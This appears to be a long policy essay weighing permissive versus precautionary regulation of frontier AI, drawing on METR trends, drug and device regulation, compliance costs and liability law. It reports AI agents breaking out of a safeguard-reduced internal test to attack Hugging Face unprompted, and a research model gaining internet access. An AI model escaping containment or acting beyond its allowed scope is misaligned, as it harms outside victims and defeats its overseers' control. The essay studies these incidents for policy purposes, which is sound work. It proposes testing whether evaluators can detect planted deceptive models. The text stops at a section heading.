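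Fifteen months passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. At the pace METR currently measures, the time horizon would grow about eighteenfold in that time. It would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between the EU AI Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It would grow nearly fivefold even in the eight months that an American agency may need for the formal steps of making a rule. A model with a horizon a hundred times longer is not a hundred times more dangerous, but a law based on this year's evidence will be about models that few people still use by the time lawmakers finish it.

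The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even if they are too long by that much, legislators would gain only a little over four months at the rate of growth METR found.

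Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. If the growth rate were right and only the level wrong, a factor of 33 would give governments about eighteen more months. Naam thinks the growth rate is wrong too, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Some gap is expected, since real work is messier than a benchmark, and Naam's figures are the best current evidence that a permissive government has time to learn.

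METR's own results also suggest that models have weak judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is reassuring because it suggests AI may not direct its own research soon, but it also means people still have to invent safety tests while the models improve rapidly. If this continues, pre-release testing could fall behind, and waiting would reveal less than Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

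### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it, restrict it to certain users or add a filter overnight. A government can also order this, as one did with Anthropic in June 2026. Controls inside the company can be even faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Few products have been as easy to recall, and this is probably the strongest practical argument for letting developers release hosted models without approval.

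Recalling a model does not undo the harm it has already done. If someone has used it to design a pathogen or steal a hospital's records, they still have the design or the records after the server is switched off. Thieves may also have copied the weights. And people come to depend on a technology, which makes withdrawing it disruptive even when it is technically easy. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after evidence emerged that they harm learning.

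Once a model's weights are published, people can keep running copies for as long as they want. This strengthens the case against release even when the harm is moderate. On the figures used above, the probability of danger below which release is better than never releasing falls from 16.7% to 9.1%, because the damage continues into the second period after everyone knows about it. The developer also can't limit the release to some users and watch what happens, as it could by offering a hosted model to half its customers.

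A developer could host the model first and publish the weights later if the hosted period goes well. This would reveal some dangers while the developer could still withhold the weights, and the developer would lose only time. But users of a hosted model can't freely retrain it to remove its safeguards, so the developer would learn little about what happens when they can.

Supporters of open models fairly reply that *h* should measure only the extra harm from a release. If criminals can already download a model of similar ability, publishing another adds little danger, while researchers and small companies still benefit. This is often right for a single release. But if every release is judged this way, capabilities can rise a little at a time until the whole stock of published models is dangerous, with no single developer responsible. Such "risk creep", as Larouche and Yu call it, is hard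 to reverse in any setting and impossible to reverse once the weights are published.

### What people noticed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show that companies and officials notice some harm from AI, but it is less clear whether anyone notices it soon enough.

OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a technology company. A small firm or a school might have taken longer to discover a similar intrusion, or blamed an ordinary hacker. Within months, the attack prompted the sponsors of the three state laws to ask for stronger measures. Permissive regulation depends on this kind of learning, but in this case it came after an outsider had been harmed.

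OpenAI's pause that September is more encouraging. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI noticed the failure, paused work and changed its methods without a licensing authority. It had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

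Supporters of requiring approval before training can draw a different conclusion from the same event. The model was still in research, so a government that monitored only products on the market would have missed it. The account also comes from OpenAI. A less careful developer, or one at greater risk of falling behind its competitors, might have carried on.

The autumn's cyberattacks were spread across many victims, which makes them a better test of public monitoring. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is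 about eight times the spring's daily rate. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Officials therefore took roughly two months to issue these warnings, which is more than half of METR's doubling time. They could see that attacks were rising, but not always why. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but that does not show which model was used. The British agency said that attackers were relying on cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Closing the resold accounts would help against the attackers who use them, but nobody could recall the open models.

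The British agency's other finding supports the permissive side. The attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. When defences work that well, *h* is fairly small, and improving them may do more good than holding back a model. Organisations that had neglected their security still suffered, and bringing them all up to standard will take time.

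Monitoring also depends on people reporting what went wrong, so the gaps in EU and British incident reporting weaken the case for early release. If officials have only a 50% chance of noticing a recoverable harm in the first period, and a dangerous model they miss does the same damage again in the second, the 16.7% threshold falls to 11.8%. If they never notice, it falls to 9.1%. A government that wants to release models early and learn from their use therefore has a particular interest in closing the reporting gaps.

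Even invited experts can't always share what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company gave a respectable reason, which was that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. But METR said much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and other experts, or a regulator without its own access, would have little chance of checking which is right.

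### Measuring what testers and monitors catch

Better records would settle part of this dispute. For each serious incident, a government could record when the harm began, when someone noticed it, when the developer or an official stopped it, and how much damage remained. If most harms ended within weeks and did little lasting damage, the case for permissive regulation of such models would be strong. If harms typically lasted longer than it takes capabilities to double, officials would usually be responding to the previous generation of models.

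The same records should include whether anyone had found the danger before release. If testers had identified most of the problems that later appeared in use, waiting for tests would be worthwhile and a developer that skipped them would have no excuse. If nearly all the problems were a surprise, longer testing would mostly delay the benefits, and the money would be better spent on monitoring. Governments could start collecting this information now, before either side's preferred law passes.

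Incident records can't settle the argument about permanent catastrophe, because a large sample would require many catastrophes. Near misses help a little, as do controlled trials of what a model enables people to do. Evaluators could also measure how reliably they detect dangerous models. A developer could secretly train several research models, some with a dangerous ability or a hidden tendency to deceive and some without, and ask outside testers to identify the flawed ones. Officials would have good reason to wait for a team's verdict on a real model if it had found nine in ten of the flawed models, but if it had found only one in ten, its approval would be poor evidence of safety.

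## What precaution costs

In the two-period calculation, waiting meant losing one period's benefits. That leaves out products that nobody develops because the rules make them unprofitable, the loss that most worries critics of precaution. Economists have studied this loss for drugs, medical devices, phone apps and small French firms. The evidence on AI is thinner and consists mostly of compliance-cost estimates.

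### Drugs and medical devices

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) examined the 1962 amendments to American drug law. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 180 days to object. The amendments removed the deadline, required proof that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

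Peltzman estimated how much of the fall the law had caused by fitting a model to the years before it, based mainly on the size of the drug market, and projecting it forward. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so the law appeared to explain the whole fall. Peltzman concluded that the law had cut good and bad drugs roughly in proportion, rather than mainly keeping out useless ones. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

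The conclusion about good and bad drugs is less certain than it sounds. In the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 new drugs from just before the law were of questionable value, compared with 9 of 94 from after it. The share fell by about half, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Peltzman also based his projection on only 15 annual observations and attributed the effects of any other changes after 1962 to the law.

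A comparison with Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy until 1971, suggests that the American efficacy requirement explains only part of the decline in new drugs per dollar of research. Between the start and the end of the 1960s, that ratio fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, as Danzon and Keuffel recount in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (2014). If the American ratio would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about two. That is still a large effect and may be an underestimate, because British companies also sold drugs in America and had to meet its rules.

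Peltzman's method has a more important limit when applied to frontier models. The article does not cover drug safety, and he calls the analysis "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs". The dispute over frontier models is largely about unusual harms and benefits.

Some of the delay in drug approval came from slow officials rather than from the requirement itself. After Congress introduced user fees and priority review in 1992, the median approval time for priority drugs fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 in 2003. The economist Mary Olson estimated that the faster reviews led to 61 to 83% more reports of fatal side effects, but the added harm offset only about 8% of the life-years patients gained from earlier access. Danzon and Keuffel note that the United States no longer gets major new drugs later than Europe.

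*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) has a stronger design than Peltzman's study. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, and companies spend an average of about $75 million getting a device in the strictest class approved. The agency has moved some types of device to a less strict class, at times that companies found hard to predict. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that stayed in their class. After a move from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by 140 to 315%, with the largest increases at small and inexperienced companies. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly.

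After the FDA moved medical devices from its middle regulatory class to the lightest, serious harms fell. Rogers attributes this partly to lawsuits, because companies could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA rules. Most of the improvement came from large companies, which can't escape a big claim by going bankrupt.

The percentages look less dramatic next to the starting numbers. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler puts the baseline for the strictest class at about eight patents a year and one new device every two years, and calls the safety results for that group mixed and somewhat noisy. A statistically insignificant rise in harm may still be real. The devices were also established types whose risks the FDA had observed for years. Rogers thinks intensive review makes sense for high-risk, groundbreaking products and finds that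 easing it early can raise risk. The study therefore supports relaxing a rule after regulators have gained experience, rather than never having the rule.

### Apps and French firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, added duties and the threat of fines to a permissive regime, without requiring apps to be approved. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

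Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a fall in launches means fewer successes as well as fewer failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues used an economic model of the app market to estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32% of the value they got from apps. The estimate does not include any gains in privacy.

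Because the GDPR affected developers worldwide, the study has no proper control group, as its authors acknowledge. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that, in the same period, Google was removing outdated apps from its store for the first time. Apple had always done so, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, much as it had before. The GDPR probably caused far fewer exits than the study's headline finding suggests.

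The fall in new apps is harder to explain away, since it was about as large on Apple's store. But it began in 2017, before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the market was maturing. The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

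Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French rules that take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other things, so a firm with 49 employees has a reason to stay small. Fewer firms just below the threshold innovated than the trend for other sizes would predict. When export demand grew, firms generally patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold.

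The researchers calculated from these patterns that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The evidence of a dip below the threshold is good, but the national figure depends heavily on their model. They also found that the rules discouraged only incremental inventions. A firm with a breakthrough expects to grow far beyond 50 employees, so it has little reason to stop at 49.

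These rules govern labour rather than product safety, but AI laws have thresholds too. A developer could stop a training run just below 10²⁶ operations to stay outside SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. It is much less likely to turn away customers to keep its revenue under $500 million, because the duties above that threshold cost far less than the lost sales.

### Nuclear reactors

Regulation can push inventors in a worse direction, and counting patents and products does not show whether it has. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules developed around the same designs. Light water reactors became the dominant type worldwide, although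 even at the time they did not look like the best option for efficiency or safety.

The same could happen to AI if a government wrote a standard around today's models. Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret. If so, a cap on size would hold back a solution to the problem it was meant to address. The reactor story is a single case, and regulation was not the only cause, since the US Navy had already chosen light water reactors for its submarines. It is still a good reason to set goals for developers and let them choose the methods. Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict developers in advance only to prevent harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Help with making a pathogen could meet that test more easily than a general fear of losing control of AI.

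### Trust and accidents

Larouche and Yu think a fair comparison would count both the cost of prior approval and the cost of going without it, which critics of approval usually leave out. Finding out whether an invention is harmful costs money under any regime. Prior approval makes the developer pay before release, whereas without it users, courts and regulators pay afterwards, sometimes after people have been hurt.

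The legal scholar Ariel Katz has argued that drug approval can encourage innovation. If buyers can't tell good drugs from bad ones, they won't pay extra for quality, and companies have less reason to invest in it. Approval acts as a trusted certificate that lets the maker of a good drug prove its quality.

The evidence for Katz's argument is mixed. In Peltzman's data, the questionable drugs from before 1962 lost about 13% of their market share each year, so doctors did learn without a certificate. Rogers found that many more companies entered when the FDA relaxed its review, so for established devices the burden of approval outweighed any gain in trust. Certification can still create demand for reliability. A hospital might be readier to buy an AI model that an official had tested for security, which is hard for a customer to check. But certification is unlikely to create much demand for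 protection against catastrophe, since few customers will pay more for a model that is less useful to terrorists.

A better argument for early precaution is that accidents lead to burdensome laws. The 1962 amendments grew out of Senate hearings about overpriced drugs of doubtful value, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed them without thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. Congress responded by requiring proof of efficacy, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. If Peltzman is right about the harm the amendments did, Americans were worse off for decades partly because of a disaster in Europe. Companies that want light regulation therefore have a strong interest in preventing the first serious accident, including one caused by a competitor.

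### What compliance costs a frontier developer

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the final Act, the components were:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Internal evaluations (five extra staff for four months) | €483,333 |
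| External evaluation | €137,948 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 |
| Total | €981,281 |

The think tank put the total investment in such a model at about €234.5 million, most of it for hardware, so compliance adds

981,281 ÷ 234,462,537 ≈ 0.42%

For a model ten times larger, the share falls to 0.07%.

The investment figure is on the high side because it includes the full price of chips that the developer can reuse. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros. If that means €30 million, compliance would add 3.3%. That is still modest, but if the compliance estimate were ten times too low, the true figure would be about a third of the training cost. The estimate could be too low, since The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules and produced it before the Act was final. A tenfold error seems unlikely,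 though, because the estimate already assumes San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation.

The estimate leaves out delay, which could cost more than the work itself. Suppose the €234.5 million sits idle while the developer spends four months on tests, and investors expect a return of 10% a year:

€234.5 million × 0.10 × 4/12 ≈ €7.8 million

That is eight times the cost of compliance, before counting lost sales of a model that may soon be out of date. Drug companies face the same problem on a larger scale, since the cost of tying up capital is about half the cost of a new drug. An AI developer can avoid much of the delay by testing during training, but it can't make an official work faster. Requiring developers to test and publish is therefore cheap, but making them wait for approval may be expensive if the regulator has too few staff.

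SB 53 should cost less than the European draft because it doesn't require outside evaluation. Even $1 million a year would be a trivial expense for any developer large enough to be subject to its main duties.

### Small companies and users

The burden is larger, relative to budget, for a company that builds an ordinary AI product. The Commission's original impact assessment put documentation for a high-risk system at €20,000 to €30,000, and setting up a quality management system at roughly €330,000. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a consultancy's analysis of the costs for smaller firms, uses an example company with 150 employees that spends €3.4 million a year on AI research and development. Together, the two expenses would come to about €360,000 at the upper end, which is nearly 11% of that company's budget but 0.15% of the investment in a model at the 10²⁵ threshold.

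Many companies already have a quality system, and setting one up is mostly a one-off expense, so 11% is closer to a worst case than an average. Intellera also criticised the Commission for calculating compliance costs as a fixed share of the whole AI market, without separating companies that build AI from those that use it. That method can produce a reasonable total without showing which companies would struggle.

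The Commission's later figures show where it thinks the burden lies. According to the European Parliament's research service, it estimated that the amendments it proposed to the AI Act in November 2025 would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI. Postponing the rules for high-risk systems would save between €68 million and €204 million. (The €5 billion by 2029 in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) covers a much wider package.)

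These numbers are rough, since the Commission did not do a separate impact assessment and conceded that some of its original cost estimates might have been too low. Even so, almost all the savings come from reducing duties on ordinary businesses. A government could drop a training requirement that applies to every office that uses a chatbot and still require strict tests of the few models that might help someone build a weapon.

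Precaution harms users when products arrive late or not at all. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, after a dispute with the Irish data protection regulator. Repealing the AI Act would not have prevented either delay.

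The Act also came too late to explain why Europe has so few frontier developers. Its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. In December 2023 The Future Society had already counted eight private-sector models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, all built by five American companies and China's Baidu. Companies may have anticipated the duties, and the GDPR was already in force, but money is a likelier obstacle. The Future Society's budget for a model at the threshold includes €135 million for graphics processors, more than a hundred times the cost of compliance.

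Safety rules do not explain every delay in Europe. Europe and the United States now require similar evidence before approving a drug, yet companies still launch many drugs later in Europe. Danzon and Keuffel attribute the gap mainly to European price controls, which give companies a reason to delay because a low price in one country can lower prices elsewhere.

### The argument from rivalry with China

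In June 2026, under pressure from the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic limited new models to approved organisations. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and export competing models. The argument works only if America has a lead, the rules would shrink it, and the lead makes people safer or the country more secure.

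The best Chinese models, which are open-weight, are some months behind the best American ones. People who want to preserve the American lead can argue that such a short lead makes every month important. The short lead also means that American restraint will not keep a capability out of circulation for long, which weakens the case for strict American rules unless other countries adopt them too.

How much a rule shrinks the lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose the lead is six months. A 30-day test before each release shortens it by one month, and the loss does not grow as long as research continues during the test. A rule that slows research by 10% shortens the lead by only 1.2 months in the first year but eliminates it after five. Licensing every large training run slows research, so it threatens the lead much more than testing finished models does.

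Stratfor's point about exports is harder to answer, because it holds even if precaution doesn't slow research. A foreign company that can't get the latest American model may build its products on a Chinese one and see no reason to switch back. But some precautions, such as strict security standards, help protect the American lead by making it harder for a foreign state to steal a model and catch up quickly.

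China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register if the service could influence public opinion. For many chatbots, this works like prior authorisation. The rules are largely about political content and exempt research and services not offered to the public in China, so they provide little evidence about the cost of testing for catastrophic risks. But Chinese developers came within months of the frontier under these rules, which is evidence against the claim that any approval requirement is ruinous.

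The link between a lead and safety is the weakest part of the argument. An army or intelligence agency can use a model before its public release, so delaying the release preserves much of the national security benefit. A lead improves safety mainly by giving a developer time to work on testing and security, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model by six weeks. If every such delay is unacceptable because it shortens the lead, the developer can never use that time. Supporters may be right to reply that a democracy should have the most powerful AI in any case, but that is a judgement about governments and does not show that a particular test does more harm than good.

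### A study that could settle it

Drug approval is the closest precedent for licensing frontier models, but it could understate or overstate how much licensing would suppress innovation. Delays could hurt AI developers more, because a model may be outdated within months, while a patent gives a drug company years to recover the cost of a delay. But licensing could also hold frontier developers back less, because they are among the richest companies in the world, and small companies accounted for much of the innovation that medical device rules had suppressed. The studies are therefore better evidence about rules that reach start-ups than about rules that apply only above 10²⁶ operations. None of them estimates the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

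A good study of how regulation affects smaller companies is already possible. The EU's rules for high-risk AI begin in December 2027, with lighter paperwork for firms below a certain size. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below that size, as Aghion and colleagues did in France. They could start collecting data now on the companies' products, hiring and funding.

A government could use a lottery to decide which frontier models to test before release. Developers would notify the regulator of every new model, and a randomly chosen half would go through a 30-day official test. Researchers would compare release dates, prices, later incidents and the dangers that testers found. If release dates vary by about a month for unrelated reasons, researchers would need roughly 16 models in each group to detect an extra delay of one month, and 64 to detect one of two weeks. Reaching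 16 per group might be feasible within a few years.

A lottery would not show whether the chance of being tested made developers invest less in research, because that would affect both groups of models equally. To detect it, the regulator would have to apply different rules to different kinds of model, as the FDA did with devices. It could, for example, exempt minor updates first and see whether developers shifted effort from new models to these updates.

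## Do courts, insurers and existing regulators deter frontier developers?

A government that doesn't require approval avoids most of these costs, but it needs another way to make developers careful. Permissive regimes rely mainly on developers expecting to pay for harm afterwards. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage its model does has a reason to test the model even if no official requires it, but one that expects to pay only a fraction of the damage will take too little care.

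### A damages claim, step by step

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to find a way into a hospital's network. The hospital has to cancel operations, and a patient dies. The hospital and the patient's family both sue the company that built the model. In most American states they would have to get through five steps:

1. Duty. The developer must have owed them reasonable care. Courts readily find such a duty when someone suffers a physical injury. They are more reluctant about the hospital's lost income, because they often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.
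2. Breach or defect. In a negligence claim, the claimants show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as a filter its competitors use. In a product liability claim, they show that the model was defective, which in many states means that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.
3. Causation. The attack would probably have failed without the model. The developer will answer that the criminal could have used another model or a search engine.
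4. Misuse by a third party. The developer will argue that the criminal's deliberate act breaks the chain of responsibility. It often does, unless the developer should have foreseen that kind of crime and guarded against it.
5. Damages. The claimants prove the size of their loss and then try to collect the money.

Breach is hard to prove while the science of testing models is immature, because nobody can say with confidence what a careful developer would have done. Disclosure laws help a little, since claimants can point to a test that the developer promised in its published framework and then skipped. Proving causation depends on records of what the criminal asked and what the model answered, and there may be none if the criminal ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

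### Negligence and strict liability

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes strict liability for advanced AI, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove a breach of the duty of care. American law already applies strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Whoever carries them out pays for the harm, whatever precautions they took. Under the same rule for AI, judges and juries would not have to work through cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. The company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the whole loss.

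Negligence and strict liability also give developers different incentives. Suppose a model would do $100 million of expected harm, and a $20 million filter would cut that to $40 million. A court would expect the filter, so under negligence the developer installs it and owes nothing for the remaining $40 million. Under strict liability the developer owes that too, so it has a reason to look for further measures, such as one that costs $10 million and prevents another $25 million of harm, even if no court would have thought to demand them. It also has a reason not to release the model if the remaining harm exceeds the profit.

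Strict liability would not remove the problem of causation. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, whereas many AI incidents involve stolen data or money. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the idea was nevertheless gaining support by October 2026, but warns that it might hold back open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to run the product itself.

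### What courts have accepted so far

The most important early ruling came in May 2025, in a case against Character.ai, a company whose users chat with fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed, and she declined at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech.

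That ruling only allowed the case to continue. The company agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). No jury decided in Garcia's case whether the design was defective or had caused the death, and other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's decision.

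Eight state attorneys general filed separate but co-ordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that three private suits filed in San Francisco that month include claims of product liability, negligence and wrongful death. In another case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has yet tested these allegations at trial.

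The Character.ai cases offer some evidence that lawsuits change behaviour. After families sued, the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. Senators were also investigating the company, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. The cases are also relatively easy for tort law, because the victim was the user and the company had the transcripts. The company could still argue that a user's suicide broke the chain of causation, but it couldn't blame a crime by a third party.

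OpenAI can't blame a user for the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test in which it had reduced their safeguards, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over attacks by its own agents, but that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. Criminal law fits such attacks even less well. The US Justice Department has long prosecuted people who break into company networks, as ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) notes, but the main federal hacking law mostly covers intentional access.

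Victims also have to know whom to sue. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. A small business might never find out who was responsible. If victims can trace only half of all incidents to a developer, the developer can expect to pay only half the damages it should.

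### Europe's new rules for defective software

European claimants will soon find it easier to claim compensation for some harms. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A company that sells a defective AI agent under its own brand is liable even if it was not at fault. Claimants must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

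The directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. In the hospital example, the patient's family might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover lost income. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It probably would not cover a model that escapes from an internal test, because it applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service.

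A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who must prove fault to win their claims, including claims for harms such as discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties split over reviving it in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that covers testing and development, which would close the gap for unreleased models. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly provides for corrective orders and for fines, which don't compensate victims.

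### Losses larger than the company

Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has. Economists call a defendant that can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof". If a developer with $50 billion in assets released a model with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and was certain to lose the resulting lawsuits, its expected payout would be at most $50 million, however much harm the disaster did.

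| Size of the disaster | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |

A safety measure that halved the risk of the largest disaster would save society an expected $500 million, but it would save the developer only $25 million. If the measure costs $200 million, a developer that cares only about its own money will not buy it under either negligence or strict liability.

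A developer's high market value adds less to deterrence than it seems to, because much of that value is expected future profit, which could vanish after a catastrophe. Character.ai was valued at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it reported between $50 million and $100 million in assets. Lawsuits were only part of the cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. A company in that condition has little left to lose from another lawsuit. The court documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not address how the bankruptcy will treat the outstanding claims.

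### Insurance and punitive damages

Governments could require developers to insure against damage they can't pay for, as they do with drivers. Suppose the developer in the example must buy $100 billion of cover. A fair premium would be $100 million, which raises its total expected cost from $50 million to $150 million, or 15% of the cost to society. Halving the risk would still save the developer at most $75 million, too little to justify the $200 million safety measure. If the insurer couldn't tell that the risk had fallen, the premium would stay the same and the developer would save only $25 million. Compulsory insurance therefore improves safety only if insurers can inspect developers and charge careful ones less.

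In the American nuclear industry, the owner of each reactor must buy $500 million of insurance, and all the owners contribute to a common pool after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion, which would cover only 1.6% of a trillion-dollar loss. But pooling also gives owners a reason to watch each other's safety, and it might do the same for the five to ten companies at the AI frontier.

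Insurers have been cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. This doesn't prove that the risk is uninsurable, since insurers introduced similar exclusions for data breaches in 2014 while a specialist market in cyber insurance was growing. But insurers cope with large risks by spreading them over many unrelated customers, and a flaw in one widely used model could hurt thousands of those customers on the same day. A trillion-dollar loss would also exceed the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which the broker Aon put at a little over $700 billion in 2025.

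The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. If a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to cover the risk the developer took. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage and had a 0.1% chance of becoming a trillion-dollar disaster. If $950 billion of that larger loss could not have been collected, the punitive award should be 0.1% of that amount, or $950 million.

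This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, since the developer pays while it still has money, but American courts could not easily adopt it. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, which would limit this one to roughly $90 million. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. And a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, the same difficulty a licensing authority would face.

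### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

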